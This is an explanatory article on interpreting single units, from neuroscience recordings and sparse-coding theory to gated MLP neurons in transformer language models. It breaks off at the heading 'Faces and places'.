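# Interpretable single units: from recordings of brain cells to the activations of neural networks

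## What a unit is, and what it means to interpret one

A brain consists of billions of cells that signal to one another, and an artificial neural network consists of thousands or millions of small elements that pass numbers to one another inside a computer. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have both tried to understand the whole by recording one element at a time while the input changes and noting what it seems to respond to. A unit is one of these elements, either a single cell in a brain or an element of an artificial network that outputs a single number. Neuroscientists have long disputed whether the unit is the right thing to study, and machine-learning researchers have now inherited the dispute. It is partly about facts concerning cells and networks, but a surprising amount of it is about what people mean by "interpret".

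### Recording a brain cell

Nerve cells communicate mainly through brief electrical impulses, or spikes. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, so their timing and number matter more than their shape. An experimenter can record them with a fine electrode beside the cell, a method called single-unit recording. The number of spikes per second is the cell's firing rate.

A visual cell's receptive field is the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its firing. The right position alone is rarely enough to make the cell fire strongly, though. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, many cells fire strongly only when a line, edge or grating falls within a small region. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) explains that the stimulus's orientation, width and apparent depth must also lie within a fairly narrow range.

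A tuning curve plots a cell's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. The rate is averaged because the same bar produces a different number of spikes each time. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* simulated spiking cells for 100 one-second runs at each point on the curve, holding two other stimulus features constant. Every tuning curve is measured with other features fixed in this way, and it may look different if they are fixed at other values. Tuning curves also depend on factors outside the stimulus. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists the animal's movements and the internal state of its brain among the influences that shift, stretch or rescale them.

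### From a weighted sum to an MLP neuron

The basic artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. The output is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 2 and −1, for example, the inputs 3 and 4 give a sum of 2 and an activation of 2, while the inputs 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of its inputs.

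Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running state for each token, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The model has 32 layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The "neurons" in a language model are usually the hidden units of the MLP. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them per layer, or 458,752 in all.

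Each neuron in a current model has three fixed vectors, all learned in training: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. The MLP starts from a rescaled copy of the running state, x. The neuron's contribution then takes four steps:

1. Compute g·x, the weighted sum of the entries of x with g as the weights.
2. Pass that number through SiLU (also called Swish), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z this is almost z itself, and for large negative z it is almost zero.
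3. Compute a second weighted sum, u·x, and multiply. The activation is a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).
4. Add a × w to the running state.

A neuron's output is one number times a fixed vector. After the last layer, the model converts the running state into a score for every possible next token.

Shazeer (2020) proposed this design, SwiGLU, and several related ones in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Google's Gemma models replace SiLU with GELU, a very similar curve.

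The gate changes what an activation can look like. A ReLU unit never goes below zero. In a gated neuron, u·x can have either sign, and nothing clips it. Here are the four cases for sums of size 4 and 3:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | −0.07 | 0.2 |

When the gate is open (g·x positive), the neuron can add a large multiple of w or subtract one. Each sign of the activation is a pole, and several recent studies interpret the two poles separately. For example, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counts poles when estimating how many neurons have one main job.

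There is a decent geometric reason for doing so. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that large activations mostly occur with the gate open and that the two signs are about equally common. When the two sums are similar in size, large positive activations come from inputs that point along g + u, and large negative ones from inputs that point along g − u. Those directions are roughly perpendicular, so the inputs that drive one pole can be unrelated to those that drive the other, but the poles' outputs are exact opposites, w and −w. Which pole counts as "positive" is an accident of training, since flipping the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) notes.

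Two poles may still be too few. The last two rows of the table show activations with the gate closed, which are small unless u·x is large, because SiLU never drops below about −0.28. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron where these activations matter. It is in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B, and its output vector closely matches the token "again". Gerstner and Schütze could see no pattern in its strongest activations with both sums positive. Its strongest activations with both sums *negative* tend to come where "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once". Both cases produce a positive activation, so a list of the largest positive values would show the patternless examples and miss the "again" ones. One neuron can't show how often this happens across a whole model.

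### Three questions about one unit

The question "What does this unit do?" can mean at least three things: what makes the unit respond, what an observer can infer from its response, and what the rest of the system does with that response. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

What makes a unit respond can differ from what an observer should infer when it responds. Suppose a unit responds to 95% of pictures of dogs and 1% of all other pictures. Dogs clearly make it respond. But if only one picture in a thousand contains a dog, fewer than one in ten of the unit's responses come from dogs, so an observer who sees it respond should infer that the picture probably doesn't contain one. The inference depends on how common dogs are as well as on how the unit responds.

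"This cell prefers vertical bars" can be a true report of what drives a cell but a poor guide to what its firing is useful for. The cell fires most at the peak of its tuning curve, but the curve is flat there, so turning the bar slightly barely changes the firing rate. On the steep flanks, the same turn changes it a lot. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) applied three measures of information to recorded sensory cells. They found that the best-encoded stimulus lies on the flank when responses vary little from trial to trial, and moves to the peak as the noise grows. The reason, according to *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, is that the peak stands out most from background firing, which helps with coarse judgments, while fine distinctions between neighboring stimuli need a steep curve.

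Another question is whether the system uses the unit's response. The response may be informative to an experimenter but irrelevant to the system, like the noise of a computer's fan. The fan speeds up under heavy load, so an observer can infer the load from the noise, but no program relies on it. Finding out whether a response is used requires following the unit's output or interfering with it, for instance by ablation, which means switching the unit off or fixing its output to see what changes.

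In language models, the texts that activate a neuron can seem unrelated even when its effect on the output is clear. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model that promotes the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Only its negative activations occur with the gate open, so its contribution is −w. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates does not include John.

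Most studies of neurons have looked at the inputs that activate them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, look first at a neuron's role in the computation and treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary. That choice is defensible, but it changes the criterion used in older work, so two groups could agree on every measurement of the "John" neuron and still disagree about whether it is interpretable. Finding a clear role for one unit also doesn't explain the system. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that neuroscientists have often found the responses of individual cells insufficient to explain how a brain computes anything.

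### Selectivity, invariance and codes

Selectivity measures how few of the tested inputs make a unit respond strongly, so it depends on which inputs were tested. Földiák gives the example of a cell that responds to faces but not to a large set of other pictures. The cell might need a full face, or only two bars in a line, since most faces have eyebrows. Invariance measures how far a unit keeps responding to the same thing when that thing's appearance changes. A cell that responds to one photograph of a person and to no other photograph, even of the same person, is extremely selective but hardly invariant.

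Both are properties of one unit across many inputs, whereas a code describes how many units together represent things. In a local code, each unit stands for one thing, as each key on a keyboard stands for one letter. A "grandmother cell", a hypothetical cell that responds to one person or object and nothing else, would belong to such a code. In a distributed code, each thing is represented by a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Computers store letters this way, as strings of ones and zeros. In a sparse code, only a small share of the units is active for any one input.

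Foldiak and Endres (2008) stress in *Sparse coding* that sparse codes and selective units are different ideas, though they usually occur together. If 100 units all respond to the same one input out of 100 and stay silent for the rest, each unit is highly selective, but that input activates the whole population, so the code for that input is not sparse.

The choice of code sets how many things a population can represent. Take 100 units that are either on or off:

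- In a local code, they can represent 100 things.
- If exactly three units are on at a time, there are (100 × 99 × 98) / 6 = 161,700 patterns.
- If any combination may occur, as in a fully dense code, there are 2^100 patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

An observer also learns less from one active unit as the code gets denser. In the local code, seeing the unit on identifies the thing. In the three-unit code, each unit belongs to 4,851 patterns, so seeing it on rules out 97% of the possibilities. In the dense code, it rules out half, leaving about 6 × 10^29.

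Capacity has another drawback, which a local code avoids. Suppose two things appear together in the three-unit code and share no units. Six units are now on, and they contain 20 different triples. If every triple has a meaning, 18 of them are false alarms, which Földiák calls "ghost" items.

This arithmetic does not determine whether the units mean anything. Földiák contrasts a code that gives each item an arbitrary set of units with one in which each unit marks a real property of the item. In the first code, a tiger could be units 12, 47 and 80 for no reason, while in the second it could be "animal", "striped" and "large". Both codes have the same number of available patterns. Every unit in the second code has a sensible description even though no unit picks out tigers, so a distributed code can still have interpretable units.

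A unit often seems to respond to several things. Neuroscientists speak of mixed selectivity when a cell responds to combinations of several variables, and machine-learning researchers call a unit polysemantic when the things appear unrelated. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with one unit or many. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another, and a single unit is the direction with all the weight on one axis. Some other direction may be easier to interpret than any axis, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. According to this hypothesis, networks store more features than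 they have units by representing them as slightly overlapping directions.

### How brain cells and artificial units differ

Klindt and colleagues compare one way of studying artificial units to recording from single cells. The methods have a lot in common, but artificial units and cells differ in ways that affect what researchers can find with these methods.

Summarizing a cell's spikes as a firing rate discards their timing, whereas an MLP neuron produces only one number per token and has no timing to discard. Brain responses are also noisy, so experimenters repeat each stimulus. In a trained network, each neuron returns the same activation when the same text is run again under the same settings, apart from tiny rounding differences.

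Excitatory brain cells push the cells they contact toward firing, and inhibitory cells push them away from it. The two types can also have different typical firing rates. In the simulation behind *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, they averaged about 8 and 12 spikes per second, respectively, for one set of inputs. An MLP neuron has no such fixed type. Its output vector raises some entries of the running state and lowers others, and changing the sign of the activation reverses all of these effects. A brain cell can fall silent but cannot fire a negative number of spikes, so negative activations have no direct counterpart in single-unit recording.

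Spikes also use energy, and Foldiak and Endres note that a brain area with a sparser code uses less because it fires fewer of them. This is a reason for brains to keep most cells quiet. In an ordinary MLP layer, the computer does the same multiplications whether an activation is 0.01 or 10, so if most neurons in the layer are nearly silent on a given token, saving energy can't be the reason.

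## The theory of single-neuron and sparse codes

Neuroscientists were arguing about whether brains should contain interpretable cells before they had recorded many candidates. Some arguments start from brain damage, and others from calculations of how much a population of cells can store. Sparse coding, the most developed theory, draws on both.

### Gnostic units and the grandmother cell

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made the first detailed case for cells that represent whole objects. In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), he predicted that single cells would represent faces, hands, emotional expressions, animate objects and places. He called these cells gnostic units and expected units for the same kind of thing to be grouped together in a "gnostic field".

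*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to three lines of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells in later stages of the visual cortex are more selective, but also tolerate more change in a stimulus's position. Konorski proposed that this trend continues in higher areas. He also knew that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, struggle to tell objects apart, and that some brain-damaged patients can no longer recognize faces. The evidence from brain damage supports Konorski's fields better than his units, because a region can be necessary for recognizing faces even if each of its cells responds to hundreds of them.

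Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, had not heard of Konorski's proposal when he told his students a story about a fictional neurosurgeon. The surgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether in person, in a photograph or upside down. He removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is, but no longer has a concept of his own mother. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to 1967 in his abstract but to about 1969 in his text. The later date fits better because the novel came out in 1969.

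Within a few years the phrase "grandmother cell" had moved from laboratory jokes into journals. Gross notes that textbooks now often use it as a straw man, to contrast with the idea that patterns across many cells represent objects. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that nobody ever made the term precise enough to test. It could mean a cell that responds to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and it was unclear whether her voice or the smell of her house should also make the cell fire. Barwich also quotes skeptics who doubted that such a cell exists but had "no good alternative to offer".

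Ridicule of the grandmother cell mostly targets a version with exactly one cell per person. The surgeon in Lettvin's story found thousands of cells for one person, and Gross's definition allows many cells with the same preference. Whether the theory requires a single cell matters for some of the objections below and for the later dispute over whether human concept cells count as grandmother cells.

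### Barlow's five dogmas

The British vision scientist Horace Barlow published *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* in 1972. Its claims, which he called dogmas while admitting that they were speculative, appear in full in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. In paraphrase:

1. To understand nervous function, one should study interactions between cells, and nothing larger or smaller, because behavior depends on how those interactions are organized.
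2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development both match a sensory neuron's trigger feature (the stimulus that sets it off) to redundant patterns in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. Each of these corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for.
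5. A high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow rejected the idea of grandmother cells, though his fourth dogma is easy to mistake for a theory of them. According to Gross, Barlow thought a single cell could not carry all the aspects of a percept. William James had written in 1890 of a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches. Barlow called his own units "cardinal" cells, because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. Several of these cells together represent a percept, much as several words make up a sentence.

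According to a stronger version of the first dogma in the body of the paper, a description of a single cell's activity, its influence on other cells and its response to theirs is enough to understand what the nervous system does. David Marr, a theorist of vision, agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, but objected that the dogma leaves out the theory of what the cells are computing. His objection seems fair, since a complete record of the activity in a calculator's circuits would not include a description of addition.

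### The case for patterns

Donald Hebb gave the classic alternative to single-neuron codes in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them strengthens. Cells that a familiar object activates together therefore become a "cell assembly" that represents the object, and activity in part of the assembly can activate the rest. A cell may belong to several assemblies, so its firing alone does not show which object is represented.

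In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued for distributed codes in artificial networks, though they granted that a local code is the easiest to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. According to University of Toronto course slides, whether a code is distributed depends on how its neurons relate to a chosen set of concepts. A "striped" unit that helps represent a tiger is therefore part of a distributed code for animals and a local code for properties.

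Paul Smolensky questioned whether units deserve special attention. His chapter on neural and conceptual interpretation, in the collection edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), describes the same network in two coordinate systems, one with an axis for each unit and one with an axis for each activity pattern. In a purely linear network, the equations have the same form in both systems, so they give no reason to single out the units. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately breaks this equivalence. Even then, the units need not be interpretable. In *Proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky points out that training does not specify what values hidden units should take.

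Three arguments against local codes come up again and again, and they apply to sparse codes to very different degrees.

The combinatorial argument against local codes is that they need too many units. It rules out a separate cell for every possible scene, but it is weak against cells for familiar things. If each thing had 18,000 cells, Lettvin's generous figure, 10,000 things would need 180 million cells, and a human brain has billions. Sparse codes mostly avoid the problem, as the three-unit code showed, but they still waste capacity when measured by information per unit. An on-off unit that is active half the time can carry 1 bit per moment, while one that is active 1% of the time can carry only 0.08 bits.

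Hinton and colleagues also showed that broad tuning can make a population more precise. Suppose each of n units responds to stimuli within a ball of radius r in a k-dimensional space. As a stimulus moves along a line, the code changes whenever the stimulus enters or leaves a ball, and the number of balls it meets is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In three dimensions, doubling the radius gives four times as many distinguishable steps. This counts against sparse codes, because with wide balls each stimulus activates many units. But wide balls also make it hard to tell apart stimuli that are close to each other and present at the same time.

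The damage argument is that losing one cell in a local code means losing a whole concept. The 100-unit codes from the previous section make the comparison concrete:

| Code | Items affected by losing one unit | Loss to each affected item |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 1% | All of its active units |
| Three units active | 3% | A third of them |
| Any combination | 50% | About a fiftieth |

Multiplying across each row gives about 1%. The codes differ in how they spread the damage, and a sparse code is much closer to the local end of the range. Spare copies of cells solve the problem for both sparse and local codes. If a brain has 18,000 mother cells, for example, losing a few hardly matters.

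*Grandmother cells* (2016) found no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognize just one highly familiar object after brain damage, and counts this as evidence against grandmother cells. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The surgeon in Lettvin's story picked out cells one by one, but a stroke destroys a patch of tissue. It would affect recognition of a single object only if that object's cells sat together and apart from the rest.

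The third argument concerns generalization. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. If the two animals share active units, whatever the network learns about one carries over to the other. In a strictly local code they share none, so the network has to represent their similarity in another way, such as through connections to common property units. A sparse code generalizes if its units mark shared properties, but hardly at all if it assigns units arbitrarily, because two random three-unit patterns share only 0.09 units on average. Random dense patterns overlap by about half, but they do so even when the things they represent are unrelated, so what the network learns about chimpanzees would also carry over to teapots. Useful generalization requires overlap that tracks similarity, which neither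 density nor sparseness guarantees. Dense mixtures do let later cells read out many different combinations, which is part of the argument for mixed selectivity.

None of this rules out highly selective cells. Pitkow (2014) observes that if someone makes a particular movement whenever a pedestrian appears, the motor neuron behind that movement has become a pedestrian detector. Under a different task, the same neuron detects something else, so a clear preference can be real but temporary.

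### Fewer spikes for the same message

The second dogma grew out of Barlow's earlier proposal, in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex remove redundancy while losing little information. He compared this to a morning newspaper, which does not report that the sun set last night because readers will assume it did unless told otherwise.

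Barlow defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. In his deliberately simple model, a noiseless fiber either fires or stays silent in each short interval. If it fires in a fraction p of intervals, its capacity is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per interval, which peaks at p = 1/2. Real fibers usually fire in fewer than half of the intervals, so a relay with a fixed number of fibers can reduce redundancy only by firing even less often, using the fewest impulses for the most common inputs.

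Barlow's smallest example has two input fibers, A and B, and two outputs, X and Y. Both inputs are uncommon, and B rarely fires without A. With made-up frequencies, the recoding looks like this:

| Inputs that fire | Times in 100 | Outputs that fire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | Neither |
| A and B | 10 | Y |
| A only | 9 | X |
| B only | 1 | X and Y |

The inputs fire 30 times and the outputs 21 times, yet each output pattern identifies its input exactly. Y copies B. X fires when only one of A and B fires. A researcher who tested A and B separately would therefore conclude that X responds to both, and would miss that X does not fire when they fire together.

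Cells that fire rarely carry less information per cell but more per spike. A cell that fires with probability 1/2 carries 2 bits per spike, and one that fires with probability 0.01 carries about 8. About 12 of the quieter cells are needed to carry as much information as one of the busier cells, but together they fire a quarter as often. Barlow noted that the sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibers, as such a code would require.

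He then speculated, "for entertainment only", that a single active cell might represent everything a person senses at a given moment. A skilled writer evokes complex scenes at about four words per second from a vocabulary of 10,000. A million cells firing a total of ten spikes per second, or about one spike per cell per day, could carry nearly four times as much information as those words. By 1972 he had replaced the single cell with a small group of active cells, which avoids needing a new cell for every scene.

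### Learning a sparse code from photographs

Barlow's principle did not specify which features the cells should prefer. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, let natural images settle that. Their method treats a small image patch x, a list of pixel brightnesses, as a weighted sum of basic patterns. The patterns are the columns of a matrix Φ, the dictionary, and the weights are a list a, with one entry for each unit. Training minimizes

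E = ‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of the penalty S, including the absolute value |a| and log(1 + a²), and got similar results with each. Together, the two terms come close to stating Barlow's second dogma, a complete representation with few active units, as a formula.

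Minimizing E alternates between two steps:

1. Inference: hold Φ fixed and find the best a for each patch. Each unit's value rises with the match between its pattern and the patch, falls when units with overlapping patterns are active, and shrinks toward zero because of the cost.
2. Learning: hold the inferred values fixed and change each pattern slightly, in proportion to its unit's value times the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

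The method also adjusts the length of each pattern. Otherwise, it could reduce the quantity it minimizes without improving the code, by making the patterns larger and the values smaller.

Penalizing the sum of the units' absolute values favors concentrating activity in a few units, while penalizing the sum of their squares favors spreading it out. For example, a dictionary might contain three patterns, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2, and the input might be (1,1). Setting the first two units to 1 reconstructs the input exactly, and so does setting the diagonal unit alone to √2. The absolute-value penalty is 2 for the first code and about 1.41 for the second, with any blend of the two falling in between, so the sparse code uses only the diagonal unit. With the sum of squares, both codes have a penalty of 2, but an even blend, with all three units active, has a penalty of only 1.

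When λ is above zero, inference also reduces activity in exchange for a small error. At λ = 0.2, the diagonal unit settles at 1.31 instead of 1.41.

Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from known sparse ingredients, including overlapping ones, and it recovered the ingredients. They then filtered ten photographs of the American Northwest to balance coarse and fine detail, and trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from them. The patterns became stable after about 400,000 patches, and most were small, oriented stripes or edges at various positions and scales.

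Simple cells, a common type in the primary visual cortex, have receptive fields like this, and the learned patterns match their measurements fairly well but not exactly. The learned patterns responded to a range of stripe widths spanning 1.1 octaves on average (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular patterns that capture the most variance, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like known receptive fields.

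The result shows that sparseness plus accurate reconstruction is enough to produce such receptive fields, but the cortex may produce them another way. Olshausen and Field expected related algorithms to produce similar patterns. Their model also left out direction selectivity and the more complicated responses of later visual areas. Its units can take negative values, unlike the firing rates of brain cells.

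Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, simulated 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spiking cells whose connections changed according to the timing of nearby spikes, with no overall objective to minimize. Trained on natural images, the cells developed a sparse code and similar striped fields, which makes it more plausible that real cortex could learn such a code. However, the model steers each cell toward an average firing rate that the researchers chose, although they did not choose which images it responds to.

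### What an electrode should find, and whether it has a name

If a brain area uses a sparse code, most of its cells should be nearly silent most of the time and respond strongly to a few stimuli. An experimenter who tries only a few dozen pictures could easily miss what a cell prefers. The theory doesn't predict how sparse the firing should be, since λ can take any value, so measured sparseness alone is a weak test of it.

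Competition between cells leads to a more distinctive prediction, which is that a second stimulus with no effect on a cell by itself should sometimes suppress the cell's response to the first. In the three-pattern dictionary, the input (1,0) activates the first unit. Adding (0,1) makes the input (1,1), and the first unit turns off because the diagonal unit now accounts for the whole input. The diagonal unit stays off for (1,0), although its pattern partly matches. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied dictionaries of this kind, with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. Barlow's version also predicts that a stimulus should evoke fewer spikes as it becomes more common.

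Neither theory requires people to have a word for what a cell prefers. The sparse coding objective has terms for error and activity, but not for meaning. If a neighbor always appears with her dog, one unit for the pair gives a lower total than two separate units, for the same reason that the diagonal unit does. In his fourth dogma, Barlow compares the complexity of a cell's trigger feature to that of a word, but most trigger features could still have no word in any human language.

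In practice, sparse codes tend to be easier to name. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. In a standard test, people try to spot an intruder among the words that score highest on one entry of the list. In one of these studies, they succeeded 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with sparse ones, so they still failed in more than a quarter of the sparse cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders directly to this line of work, and researchers use them in the same hope that sparse codes will be easier to name.

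## Recordings from single neurons in animals

Physiologists had been recording single cells for decades before Barlow published his dogmas, and their results made interpretable cells seem plausible. Most early experiments used frogs, cats or monkeys, and the experimenters picked the stimuli by hand.

### From a frog's muscle to the bug detector

In 1926, Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman cut away strips of a frog's muscle until only one stretch-sensitive organ remained. They loaded the muscle and recorded the impulses in the organ's nerve fiber. The impulses were all the same size, as Bewick and Banks (2014) explain in *Mechanotransduction in the muscle spindle*, and a stronger stimulus changed only how often they came. This is the main justification for summarizing a cell's activity as a firing rate. The fiber was also easy to interpret because the experimenters had only one quantity to vary.

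Fibers from the eye are harder to interpret. In the 1930s, Haldan Keffer Hartline recorded single fibers from the frog's optic nerve and found three kinds. ON fibers fire when a small spot of light appears, OFF fibers fire when it disappears, and ON-OFF fibers fire briefly at both moments. Barlow (1953) found that light at the far edge of an ON-OFF cell's receptive field weakens its response to light at the center, so the cell responds more to uneven lighting than to uniform light. These cells were also very sensitive to movement. Barlow suggested that they might be "fly detectors", because a small moving disk excited them and made frogs snap at it.

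In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that using spots of light as stimuli had limited what researchers could find. They placed a frog's eye at the center of an aluminum hemisphere 14 inches across and used magnets to move objects over its inner surface while recording from fibers in the optic nerve and from their endings in the brain. The objects included disks, squares, strips, dotted patterns and a color photograph of flowers and grass taken from a frog's point of view. They sorted the fibers into four main groups, which responded to sharp contrasts, small convex dark objects, moving edges and dimming. They did not report how many fibers they recorded.

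The convexity detectors became famous. Each fiber responded when a small dark object entered its receptive field and kept responding if the object stopped there. Jerky movement worked better than smooth movement. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced an excellent response, but moving the photograph alone, or with the object fixed to it, produced none. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers", and other researchers now usually call them "bug detectors".

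The photograph is a good control because it shows that movement and small dark details are not enough on their own to excite the fibers. Other results fit the name less well. The corner of a large dark square also excited the fibers, although its straight edge did not. The experiments did not test whether a frog without these fibers would stop catching flies. "Dark, convex and moving against its background" describes what the fibers respond to, whereas "bug" is a guess about what the response is for. Lettvin and colleagues said that they named each fiber after the quality that excited it most, and that they thought it hardly possible to measure the effect of each property of a moving pattern separately.

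*Adaptation-Dependent Synchronous Activity Contributes to Receptive Field Size Change* (2012) still uses the four groups to classify cells in the bullfrog's retina. It also reports that the receptive fields of 70 dimming detectors shrank by about a fifth, on average, as the cells adapted to a flickering pattern. A cell can therefore keep its label while the area it responds to changes.

### Oriented edges

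For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells in the primary visual cortex of 24 lightly anesthetized cats. They based their conclusions on 45 of these cells, each studied for two to nine hours. One cell fired weakly when a spot 1° wide (about half the width of a thumb at arm's length) fell on the center of its receptive field. It did not respond to a spot that covered the whole field. A vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, made it fire strongly, but the same slit turned horizontally produced no response.

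A map of the receptive field explains all four results. Light in a narrow vertical strip excited the cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. The vertical slit covered only the excitatory strip, but the horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and much more of the inhibitory areas beside it.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, extended this to 303 cells in 40 cats. They classified 233 as simple, meaning that a map made with small spots usually predicted, at least roughly, the cell's response to other shapes. The other 70 were complex. These cells also preferred a particular orientation, but the slit or edge could often be anywhere in the receptive field, and spot maps did not predict their responses.

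Simple cells are about the best evidence that a single cell can be interpretable, because a description based on one set of stimuli predicts the responses to another. Hubel recalled in his Nobel lecture that the first clear response to an orientation came by accident, from the faint shadow of a glass slide's edge as he and Wiesel pushed it into the projector. They found the preferred stimulus of one complex cell only by trying many shapes. But they found orientation preferences in cell after cell, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how they found any one of them. The boundary between simple and complex cells is less certain. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they conceded that some of these might have turned out to be complex.

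### The hand cell

Charles Gross and his colleagues took the same approach to the inferior temporal cortex, which monkeys need to tell objects apart. They reported in 1969 that cells there had very large receptive fields, over 10° across, which nearly always included the center of gaze. Bars and spots often did not excite these cells.

Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972), in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, describe finding the most famous of these neurons. The cell, in an anesthetized monkey, had not responded to any light stimulus, but it fired vigorously when they waved a hand in front of the screen. They spent the next 12 hours testing it with paper cutouts. The more a cutout looked to the experimenters like the shadow of a monkey's hand, the more strongly the cell responded, and no simple physical property of the cutouts explained this ranking.

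The ranking is better evidence than the first chance response to a waving hand, because the cell responded more strongly to shapes that looked more like a hand. It shows that at least one cell responded more to some complicated shapes than to simple ones. It can't show that a hand was the best stimulus for the cell, which might have responded even more to an untested shape, such as a leaf. A single cell also can't show how common such cells are.

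The search was not neutral either, because experimenters who choose each cutout after seeing the response to the last one tend to move toward an idea they already have. In 1968, Gross had reviewed Konorski's book, which predicted hand cells. The result is in one way more impressive because Konorski made the prediction before anyone had found such a cell. But he predicted several kinds of unit, and eventually finding a match for one of them in an open-ended search is fairly weak confirmation.

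A fairer test is to show every cell the same wide range of stimuli. *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque* (Desimone, Albright and colleagues, 1984) was the first systematic survey of this kind, and it used edges and bars as well as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Many cells responded well to nearly everything. Others were selective for shape, color or texture, and only a small group responded selectively to faces or hands. The responses to faces and hands depended on the arrangement of many specific features, and the preference held when the stimulus changed size or position.

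Finding an object that excites a cell does not establish which of its features the cell responds to. Kobatake and Tanaka (1994) started with objects that excited a cell and simplified them step by step for as long as the response stayed strong. One cell that responded to a water bottle responded just as well to an upright ellipse with a bar sticking out of the bottom. If they had tested only the bottle, they could have concluded that the cell responded specifically to bottles.

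### Faces and places

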